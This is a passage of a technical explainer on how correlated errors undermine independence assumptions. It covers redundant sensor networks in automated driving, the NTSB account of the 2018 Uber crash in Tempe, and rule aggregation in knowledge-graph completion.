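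Averaging the probabilities removes the veto. For Zadeh's doctors it gives meningitis and concussion 49.5% each and a tumour 1%. Averaging also removes the benefit of agreement, since ten independent reports of 0.9 still average 0.9. A compromise is to assume, as in Shafer's discounting, that each detector has a small chance of reporting nonsense. If that chance is 1% and a nonsense report is equivalent to a coin toss, no report can fall below a probability of 0.005, so one detector can lower the odds by a factor of at most about 200. The nine detectors would then prevail with odds of more than a million to one. But if a detector really is as reliable as its scores suggest, its most confident reports now count for less than they should.

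## Redundant perception networks in automated driving

An automated car usually carries cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If separate networks process the data from different sensors, and the car brakes whenever any of them reports a pedestrian, it overlooks a pedestrian only when every network does. Developers who estimate how often this happens by multiplying the networks' miss rates are treating the misses as independent. If the misses tend to coincide, the estimate is too low and the car seems safer than it is.

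### Why developers want independent subsystems

Multiplying the networks' error rates is attractive mainly because it makes testing practical. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from Mobileye, sets a target of one accident caused by the car per billion hours of driving. Checking this directly would take over a billion hours of recorded driving, about as much as 3.3 million American drivers do in a year.

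The paper proposes three subsystems that use different technologies and vote, so the car misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Let p be the miss rate of each subsystem, and suppose that any two miss the same danger at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. There are three pairs, so the combined miss rate is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to "ghosts", which are detections of dangers that do not exist, so the total error rate is at most 6cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under the target. The paper concludes that about 10⁵ test examples are enough, instead of 10⁹.

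The paper argues from the physics of the sensors that c is small. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can interfere with it, while cameras have the opposite weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. The paper predicts that in such weather cameras will miss objects and lidar will report objects that aren't there, and it counts these two kinds of error separately.

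Mobileye later described a design with two subsystems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash simultaneously. Mobileye's account of its safety method gives the probability of missing a critical object as "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the design cuts the data needed to validate the system from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

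Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, calculates the reliability of a redundant system for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Each of the two subsystems should run for an average of 10,000 hours between failures that could cause an accident. Multiplying the two figures gives 100 million hours for the pair, and a fleet of 100 cars could check one subsystem in a few months. Weast calls the pair 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's figure of 50,000 hours between human-caused injury accidents makes it 2,000 times safer.

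The design has a benefit that does not depend on the multiplication. If mud covers a camera lens, the radar and lidar subsystem can still drive the car.

### The joint-failure formula

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work out what happens when the errors are not independent. Suppose each of two networks fails with probability p. The probability that both fail is p² plus the covariance of the failures. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

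P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p².

If two perception networks each fail with probability p = 1 in 10,000, and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, they fail together with a probability of about ρp, or one in a million. If their failures were independent, that probability would be p², or one in 100 million. Joint failures are therefore about 100 times more frequent than independence predicts.

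Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that one network fails when the other has failed, which is about ρ + p. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that the networks share about 1% of their failures, for instance because some pedestrians stand half hidden behind a parked van. Even this small overlap dominates the result once the networks are good:

| Each network misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if ρ = 0.01 | Ratio |
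|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 990,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1,001 |

A second network is still worth having, because the pair fails about 100 times less often than one network alone. But multiplying the two miss rates overstates this gain, giving a factor of 10,000 when each network misses 1 in 10,000 and 100,000 when each misses 1 in 100,000.

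The formula also gives a value for Mobileye's c, about 1 + ρ/p. With p = 10⁻⁵, the 2017 target requires a c of no more than 1.7, so ρ must stay below 0.000007. If ρ is 0.01, c is about 1,000 and the paper's limit on the error rate rises to 600 times the target. If a developer knew nothing about the dependence, which is the situation covariance intersection was designed for, they could claim only the upper Fréchet bound, p, so adding the second network would not lower the error rate they could claim.

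### Proving that the correlation is low

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the cost of testing from German traffic figures for 2019, when about four people died per billion kilometres driven. In their most favourable scenario, automated cars must be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception errors may cause at most half of the remaining deaths, or one per 5 billion kilometres. A test of N kilometres without a fatal error demonstrates this with 95% confidence only if (1 − p)ᴺ is below 0.05, where p is the allowed death rate per kilometre. N must therefore be about 3/p, or 15 billion kilometres. With one labelled image for every ten metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

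Two independent subsystems would reduce the requirement to 52 million images. If ρ is 0.01, it rises again to 36.9 billion, about 700 times as many.

The developer would also have to show that ρ is that low. Suppose each of two networks must miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. About 37,000 examples without an error are enough to show this for each network with 95% confidence overall, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the networks' errors are dependent. At ρ = 0.01, both networks fail together on about one example in a million, so a set of 37,000 would probably contain no joint failure whether or not the networks are independent.

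To show that the networks fail together only once in 100 million examples, the developer needs to run both on about 300 million examples, which is the test that redundancy was supposed to replace. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the margin of error of a measured correlation ρ, which shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of examples. Independence can only be assumed if ρ is no larger than each network's failure rate p, and narrowing the margin to p = 10⁻⁴ takes about 1.96²/p², or 380 million examples.

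A weaker claim needs less data. About 3 million examples without a joint failure would show that joint failures occur less than once in a million examples, but both networks must process every example. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two development fleets, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Neither fleet can record a joint failure, so their data cannot show how often the two subsystems would miss the same pedestrian.

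### Experiments with small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on handwritten letters from EMNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10 to measure how correlated the networks' errors were. They varied whether the two networks shared their training data, their architecture and their method of choosing random starting weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation. Separate training data lowered it most, but also made the networks less accurate.

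The last two columns in the following table come from putting the paper's averages into the joint-failure formula:

| Images | Training data | Correlation of errors | Accuracy of one network | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Shared | 0.71 | 91% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.73–0.74 | 72% | 7.7% | 23% |
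| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66% | 11% | 26% |

On the letters, the lower correlation barely changed how often both networks were wrong. On the photographs, they were wrong together more often, because the loss of accuracy outweighed the lower correlation. Developers comparing designs should therefore look at the rate of joint errors, not just the correlation.

Differences in how hard the images are do not seem to fully explain the correlation. If they did, errors would be independent among images of similar difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by sorting the images into eight equal groups by the networks' entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes and is low when the network is confident. The errors remained correlated in every group, most strongly where the networks were most confident. For letter networks with separate training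 data, the correlation was 1.0 in the most confident group, about 0.9 in the fifth and between 0.25 and 0.28 in the least confident.

A rule that requires two networks to both be confident acts only in the cases where the second network adds least. But confident networks make few errors, so the highest error correlations were probably estimated from a small number of images. Mislabelled test images could also raise these correlations, since two networks that classify such an image correctly would both count as wrong.

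### Training networks to make different errors

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation through training. When one network chose a wrong class, they penalized the other for giving that class a high probability. With a moderate penalty, the correlation on the letters fell to about 0.5. The two networks' combined answer, found by adding their probabilities, became almost one percentage point more accurate, up from 93.5%. With the strongest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%.

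In groups of five networks, the effect of the correlation depends on the rule. The middle column below gives the result for five independent networks that are each 91% accurate, and the right-hand column gives the measured result for five networks trained separately in the ordinary way.

| Requirement | If errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one network is right | 99.999% | 96% |
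| At least three are right | 99.4% | 92% |
| All five are right | 62% | 85% |

Because the errors coincide, all five networks are wrong together, or right together, much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. If a car brakes when any one of the five reports a pedestrian, assuming independence understates the share of pedestrians it misses. If it brakes only when all five agree, assuming independence overstates that share. Training the five networks with a strong penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, but one network's accuracy fell to 39%.

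Giving networks different inputs lowered the correlation between their errors more than training them differently did. In another experiment, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24. Each network alone was right on 70% to 82% of the digits, and at least one was right on 97%. All five were wrong on the remaining 3%, which is about 30 times the share expected from those accuracies if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlations in their experiments would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

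### What cameras and lidar miss together

These experiments do not establish how well redundancy works in a car. The networks were small, classified one centred symbol or object per image, and misclassified 8% to 34% of the images, while a car needs far lower error rates. Different views of a digit are also much more alike than a photograph and a laser scan. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

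Measurements on real sensor data now exist. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. For each of 187,544 objects, they recorded whether both detectors, one or neither had found it. Adding their categories gives each detector's miss rate, and multiplying the two rates gives the prediction under independence:

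| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The correlation between the two detectors' misses is 0.40 over all objects. Distance explains part of it, because distant objects are harder for both sensors. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance matters more for camera detectors than for lidar detectors. But the misses are correlated within each distance band too, from 0.16 in the nearest to 0.51 in the farthest. Cao and colleagues looked for combinations of features that go with failure. Of the pedestrians who were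 far away and reflected few laser points, 82% were missed by both detectors.

The sensors complement each other to some extent. The camera detector was the only one to find 8.6% of all objects, and the lidar detector was the only one to find 22.4%. The camera helps most with small objects. It was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

The miss rates are high partly because they count every labelled object, however distant or hidden, and because a detector gets credit only if its box overlaps the true one enough. Both detectors are published research models, whereas a production car would track objects over many frames and could ignore those too far away to matter. The table therefore does not give the rate of dangerous misses, or show whether the correlation would persist among much rarer errors. If the correlation of 0.16 for nearby objects held at a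 miss rate of 1 in 10,000, joint misses would be about 1,600 times as frequent as they would be if the misses were independent.

There is less evidence on false alarms. *VaLID* (2024) compared detectors on KITTI, an older collection of driving data. The lidar detector reported nonexistent objects at every confidence level, while the camera detectors' false alarms had a different distribution across the levels. This fits Mobileye's expectation that the sensors make different errors, but the comparison does not measure how often two sensors report the same nonexistent object.

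Using sensors with different measuring principles often reduces shared causes of faults but cannot remove them entirely, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) helps to identify such causes. It sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine several causes. One shared cause is heat, which can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, so it could affect both parts of a radar and lidar subsystem at once.

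Possenti and colleagues also published a toolkit with 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. They illustrate the effects on camera images, lidar scans and radar scans but do not measure how often two detectors then fail together. Developers could use the toolkit to measure this. If both detectors fail on a tenth of the scenes with a given fault, a few hundred altered scenes would be enough to show it, whereas ordinary driving might take millions of kilometres to reveal it. Developers would still need to know how often the fault occurs on real roads.

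### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case shows how a system can lose information about its uncertainty when perception passes results to the rules. It is not an example of wrongly multiplied probabilities. Nor did two sensors miss the same person, since radar and lidar both detected her more than five seconds before the impact.

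The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the collision from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras and gave each object one label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Rules then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label.

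- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of moving along that lane.
- An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could predict a crossing from the pedestrian's movement if the label stayed the same.
- Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

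The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when the radar first detected the woman. The software's reading of her then changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
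| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its labels for her alternated, a sign that it could not identify her, but the rules received only the current label and treated it as certain. The NTSB's table contains no confidence scores, so it does not show whether the scores behind the labels were well calibrated.

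Passing the probabilities of all the labels to the rules would probably not have been enough. None of the labels the software chose came with a goal of crossing the road, so averaging their predicted paths would not have produced a crossing. The pedestrian's earlier positions were better evidence because they showed an object moving towards the car's lane, whatever the object was, but the software discarded them each time it changed the label.

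At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases. After that second, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the human operator, distracted by a mobile phone throughout the trip, failed to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor management of safety risks, weak oversight by the state, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

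The car had a second system that could have reacted, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

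After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the revised software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because Uber changed many parts of the software, the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

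## Many rules for one fact: completing knowledge graphs

Measuring how often two car sensors miss the same pedestrian takes a lot of driving, because good sensors rarely miss one. Dependence is easier to study in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Anna, studied at, Heidelberg). Every large graph lacks many true facts. Programs called rule learners help fill the gaps by searching the graph for regularities and expressing them as rules, for example that people who live in London speak English.

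The confidence of such a rule is a frequency that a program can count:

confidence = predictions that are already in the graph / all predictions.

If a rule predicts 1,000 facts and the graph contains 640 of them, its confidence is 0.64. Because this confidence comes from counting facts and not from a neural network's estimate of its own reliability, the main open question is how to combine several rules that predict the same fact. Such overlap is constant. The rule learner AnyBURL, for example, produced about five million rules from a graph of 272,115 facts. It starts from a known fact, follows random links and replaces the names along the path with variables. From "Max speaks English", "Max lives in the UK" and "the UK's language is English", it can derive the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in.

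### Does Anna work for Google?

Patrick Betz and colleagues illustrate the problem in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* with three rules that all predict that Anna works for Google:

| Grounds for the prediction | Confidence of the rule |
|---|---|
| Anna was an intern at Google | 0.64 |
| Anna studied in the place where Google is located | 0.44 |
| Anna's university cooperates with Google | 0.41 |

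The noisy-or gives 1 − 0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59 = 0.88. The usual alternative is to take the maximum, 0.64, and ignore the other rules. AnyBURL does this, and Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) still score AnyBURL's predictions that way in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*.

The two rules about Anna's university rely on nearly the same evidence. Companies tend to cooperate with nearby universities, so a person who meets one rule's condition often meets the other's, and the cooperation adds little evidence beyond the location.

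The choice of formula can also change which candidate comes first. Lisa was never an intern at Google, but both university rules apply to her, so she gets 0.67 from the noisy-or and 0.44 from the maximum. Suppose Tom was an intern there and neither university rule applies to him, so both formulas give him 0.64. Lisa then ranks above Tom under the noisy-or but below him under the maximum. If the two university rules rest on the same evidence, Tom should come first.

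### The assumption behind each formula

Betz and colleagues treat each rule as a statement that is either true or false, and its confidence as the probability that it is true. A predicted fact is true if at least one of the rules that predict it is true. If the rules are independent, the fact's probability is the noisy-or of their confidences. Betz and colleagues prove that the probability is exactly the maximum confidence if every pair of rules has the strongest correlation that their confidences allow.

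To see why, imagine 100 possible worlds. The internship rule is true in 64 of them, the location rule in 44 and the cooperation rule in 41. If the rules are as strongly correlated as possible, the 41 worlds lie within the 44, and the 44 within the 64, so at least one rule is true in 64 worlds. If the rules are independent, at least one is true in about 88. If they overlap as little as possible, at least one is true in all 100. The strongest possible correlation is usually below 1, because rules with different confidences cannot be true in exactly the same worlds. It is 0.66 for the internship and location rules and 0.94 for the location and cooperation rules.

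The maximum is therefore the most cautious value in this model. The real frequency can still be lower, because a rule's confidence is an average over all its predictions, and those it shares with another rule may be correct less often than the rest. *Fusing Data with Correlations* gives an example of this, in which five programs extract ten facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. A program's precision, the share of its facts that are correct, corresponds to a rule's confidence.

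| Programs that agree | Precision of each | Maximum | Noisy-or | Correct among the facts they all extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 3 of 5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.57, 0.43, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 of 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 2 of 2 |

Programs 1, 4 and 5 use similar patterns on the text of the page, so they make the same mistakes. Program 3 reads the information box, and when it agrees with program 1, their answer is more likely to be right than either formula predicts. The counts are tiny, but the same thing can happen with rules. The direct fix is to count how often a group of sources is right when they all agree. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of sources, and with millions of rules, most groups would share too few predictions for a reliable count.

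### Results on four graphs

Betz and colleagues compared the formulas on four public graphs. WNRR contains relations between English words, and the other three contain general knowledge. For each hidden test fact, the program receives a question such as "Anna works for whom?" and ranks the possible answers. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives 1 point if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and averages these points over all questions.

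The rules came from AnyBURL and from AMIE3, a learner that starts with short rules and adds conditions. "Ties broken" means that candidates with the same best rule are ranked by their second-best rule, then their third, and so on. The last column applies the noisy-or to the top rules, and the program chooses how many to use for each relation on separate validation data.

| Rules and graph | Maximum | Maximum, ties broken | Noisy-or, all rules | Noisy-or, top five rules | Noisy-or, selected number |
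|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, FB15k-237 | 0.321 | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.347 | 0.349 |
| AnyBURL, WNRR | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| AnyBURL, CoDEx-M | 0.309 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.317 | 0.326 |
| AnyBURL, YAGO3-10 | 0.477 | 0.566 | 0.456 | 0.560 | 0.568 |
| AMIE3, FB15k-237 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.284 | 0.273 | 0.292 |
| AMIE3, WNRR | 0.445 | 0.450 | 0.424 | 0.426 | 0.450 |
| AMIE3, CoDEx-M | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.269 |
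| AMIE3, YAGO3-10 | 0.431 | 0.473 | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.479 |

With AnyBURL's rules, the noisy-or over all rules does worse than even the plain maximum on three of the four graphs. Most of the loss is at the top of the ranking. On WNRR, the noisy-or ranks the right answer first for 39.1% of the questions, compared with 45.7% for the maximum with ties broken, but the two are close in how often they rank it in the top ten (56.0% and 57.4%). Limiting the noisy-or to five rules recovers nearly all of the loss, because five overlapping rules can inflate a score much less than hundreds can.

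The clear exception is AMIE3 on FB15k-237, where the noisy-or scores 0.284 and the maximum with ties broken scores 0.247. AMIE3 found about a fifth as many rules in this graph as AnyBURL did, and fewer rules predicted each candidate, so there may have been less redundancy to inflate the scores. But a small set of rules evidently isn't always an independent one, since the noisy-or still scored lower on WNRR, where AMIE3 found only 3,426 rules.

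### Grouping rules that say the same thing

Between the two extremes, a program can try to detect redundant rules. *SAFRAN* (Ott, Meilicke and Samwald, 2021) gives an example with three rules that predict that John speaks English. The general rule, that people speak the language of the country they live in, has a confidence of 0.9. A version that applies only to John has 0.7, and a version that applies only to English has 0.6. All three rely on the same two facts about John and the UK, yet the noisy-or combines their confidences into 0.988.

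Their method works in three steps:

1. For each pair of rules, divide the number of facts that both predict by the number that at least one predicts.
2. Put two rules in the same cluster if this overlap exceeds a threshold.
3. Take the maximum within each cluster and combine the clusters with the noisy-or.

In the example, the three rules should form one cluster, which gives 0.9. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the overlap can be small even when one rule is a special case of another. If the general rule predicts 1,000 facts and the English version predicts 100 of them, the overlap is only 0.1. SAFRAN therefore searches for separate thresholds for each relation and each type of rule, and keeps those that give the best ranking on validation data.

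As a simpler alternative, Ott and colleagues let the program choose between the maximum and the noisy-or for each relation. For questions asking for the subject of a fact in FB15k-237, the maximum worked better for 130 relations and the noisy-or for 93, so neither assumption suits every relation.

Clustering raised the MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.355 with the maximum to 0.389, but the gain on WNRR and YAGO3-10 was less than 0.01. When Betz and colleagues compared the methods, SAFRAN reached only 0.357 on FB15k-237 after a search of about 24 hours, while the noisy-or over five rules scored 0.347 in a minute and a half. The gain was larger on a biomedical graph that Ott, Graf and colleagues (2020) used for an earlier version of SAFRAN in *Scalable and interpretable rule-based link prediction for large heterogeneous knowledge graphs*. The noisy-or ranked the right answer first for 7.5% of the questions,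 the maximum for 19.5% and SAFRAN for 22.3%.

Overlapping predictions are an imperfect sign of shared evidence. Two rules may rely on the same triple for Anna and on different triples for Lisa, but a cluster treats them alike in both cases. In *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*, Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023) instead collect the triples that the five most confident rule applications use for a candidate. A small neural network then scores the resulting graph, so it can detect when two rule applications use the same triple. The network replaces a formula whose assumptions a person can state, and its score needs its own calibration.

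### Good rankings, unknown probabilities

These comparisons don't show whether 0.88 or 0.64 is closer to the probability that Anna works for Google. The MRR depends only on the order of the candidates, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. The number of rules and SAFRAN's thresholds are also chosen to improve the ranking, not to make the probabilities correct.

Even a single rule's confidence differs from the probability that a new prediction is right. As Eiter and colleagues explain, the standard definition counts every predicted fact that is absent from the graph as an error, but these are the facts a user wants the rule to supply. Suppose a rule predicts 1,000 facts, of which 640 are in the graph, so its confidence is 64%. If the graph contains 80% of all true facts of this kind, then 800 of the predictions are true, including 160 of the 360 new ones (44%).

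Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, give the general formula. If a prediction is true with probability p and the graph records a true fact with probability ρ, then an absent prediction is true with probability

p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.8, this is again 44%. Nobody knows ρ, and only the product pρ, here 0.64, can be read from the graph. AMIE3 instead counts an absent fact as an error only if the graph already has an answer to the same question. If the graph lists no employer for Anna, a predicted employer does not count against the rule. If it lists one, any other predicted employer counts as an error, on the assumption that she has only one.

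Researchers have measured calibration mainly for embedding models, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers and compute a score for each triple. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2019) found that the probabilities usually derived from these scores are poorly calibrated and that corrections fitted on labelled triples improve them. Measuring and correcting calibration is difficult because the standard graphs contain no false facts. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) treats every answer other than the hidden one as false, and tests only questions that ask which relation links two entities. Such questions usually have few right answers.

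Shihab and colleagues trained their model using a language model's ratings of how plausible candidate facts are. On FB15k-237, their model had an ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.082 for a standard embedding model after temperature scaling and 0.045 for an ensemble. On NELL-995, whose facts a program extracted from web pages, the figures were 0.025, 0.091 and 0.052. Another model ranked the answers on FB15k-237 slightly better, with an MRR of 0.368 against 0.365.

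Shihab and colleagues claim calibration only for the mixtures of true and false candidates that they tested. If a model is calibrated on a mixture in which half the candidates are true, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a candidate is true. If the same model is applied to a mixture with nine false candidates for every true one, and its scores separate them equally well, those odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The share of true candidates is far smaller still when a rule learner considers every pairing of a person with a company.

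### Facts that programs extracted

The rules also need facts to start from, and in many graphs those facts are uncertain too. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, studied 1.6 billion facts that 12 Google programs had extracted from more than a billion web pages. About 30% were correct, judging by those that could be checked against Freebase, a database with manually verified facts. In a sample of 25 false ones, only one came from a false statement on a page. The programs introduced the other errors, for instance by confusing a musical with the novel of the same name.

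Dong and colleagues computed a probability for each fact with a noisy-or, treating every combination of a program and a page as an independent source. Compared with the share of facts that were correct, the probabilities were too high above about 0.4 and too low below that. One program can make the same mistake on thousands of pages, and the noisy-or counts each page as new evidence. Facts with 100 such sources were correct only 60% of the time. If each source had an independent 30% chance of being right, the noisy-or would give a probability that differs from 1 only in the sixteenth decimal place. Agreement between different programs was a much better sign that a fact was correct. Among facts with equally many sources, those found by at least eight programs were on average 70% more accurate than those found by only one.

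The team then grouped the sources more finely, dropped the unreliable ones and used Freebase to estimate each source's initial accuracy. After this, 94% of the facts with a probability above 0.9 were correct, but so were 20% of those with a probability below 0.1. The method assumed that each question has one answer, so the probabilities of a person's several children had to share a total of 1. The 94% is probably an underestimate, because of 20 facts that the method rated as certain and Freebase contradicted, ten were correct but missing from Freebase. Another eight were extraction errors that one or two programs had repeated on many pages.

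Language models now do much of this extraction. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, had four models extract facts from 500 documents in five configurations. At most 53% of the facts they could check were correct. If a rule needs two facts that are each correct with probability 0.53, the probability that both are correct is 0.28 if their errors are independent, and anywhere from 0.06 to 0.53 if the dependence is unknown. The two facts usually share an entity, such as the country in "John lives in the UK, and the UK's language is English". If a model has confused that entity with another, both facts are likely to be wrong, so multiplying their probabilities tends to underestimate the probability that both are correct. Several rules that rely on the same confused entity fail together, so combining them with noisy-or gives too high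 a probability.

Dependence between errors did not matter in every task. Lin and colleagues simulated a review in which people can correct only some of the errors. A model of joint errors selected facts for review about as well as one that treats errors in the two entities and in the relation as independent. A common shortcut ranks entities for review by their error probability times the number of facts they appear in. This left about four percentage points more of the errors uncorrected. The shortcut counted a fact as repaired once the entity was correct, even if the relation was also wrong.

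Some systems compute a fact's confidence without using any frequency. The system in *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) multiplies a base confidence by the strength of the evidence and by 1, 0.85 or 0.7, depending on whether the text states the fact explicitly, implies it or only allows an inference. It adds 0.15 if an earlier fact supports the new one. An implied fact with a base confidence of 0.9 and evidence of strength 0.8 gets 0.61, or 0.76 with support. If the supporting fact comes from the same misread document, one error is counted as two pieces of evidence.

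### Carrying bounds through a proof

A system can also avoid any assumption about dependence by giving each statement a lower and an upper probability and applying the Fréchet bounds at every step. Lakshmanan and Sadri, in *On A Theory of Probabilistic Deductive Databases*, attach such intervals to both facts and rules. For Anna, suppose an extraction program supplies these inputs:

- "Anna studied at this university" has a probability between 0.90 and 0.95.
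- "The university cooperates with Google" has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95.
- "Anna was an intern at Google" has a probability of 0.95.

The cooperation rule needs the first two facts, which hold together with a probability between 0.75 and 0.95. Adding the rule's 0.41 as a further premise gives a probability between 0.16 and 0.41. The internship rule gives one between 0.59 and 0.64. The probability that at least one of the two arguments succeeds lies between 0.59 and 1. If everything were independent, it would lie between 0.73 and 0.75.

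The range widens with every premise. With ten premises at 0.95, it runs from 0.5 to 0.95, while the product is 0.60. With twenty, it runs from 0 to 0.95, which rules out almost nothing. *Logical Credal Networks* (2021) describes intervals from such logics as excessively wide and adds independence assumptions where the programmer can justify them.

Partial knowledge of how the rules depend on each other narrows the range. *Hybrid Probabilistic Programs* (2013) lets a rule's writer choose between independence, positive correlation and ignorance for each combination. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) accepts any range of correlations. For Lisa's two university rules, ignorance gives a range of 0.44 to 0.85. Knowing only that the correlation is not negative lowers the upper end to the noisy-or's 0.67, and a correlation of exactly 0.5 gives 0.55.

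When rules feed into each other, a statement can end up counting as evidence for itself. Suppose "Anna is a colleague of Ben" has a probability of 0.5 based on a document, and a rule with a confidence of 0.8 says that being colleagues works in both directions. The program derives "Ben is a colleague of Anna" at 0.4, and from that derives the original statement again at 0.32. If it combines this with the document's 0.5 by noisy-or, the probability of the original statement rises to 0.66, then to 0.71 in the next round, and approaches 0.735 without ever reaching it. The correct value is still 0.5, since no new evidence has arrived. Two radar stations that keep exchanging the same estimate become overconfident in the same way. Taking the maximum instead of noisy-or keeps the probability at 0.5. Lakshmanan and Sadri prove that some recursive programs in their framework never finish, and that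 the computation takes only polynomial time if the recursive rules combine their supports by the maximum.

Like covariance intersection, the bounds protect against unknown dependence but not against wrong confidences. If the ten premises with confidence 0.95 are right only 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten hold in 20% of cases, below the guaranteed minimum of 50%.

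## Pedestrians read as red lights: reasoning shortcuts in a driving benchmark

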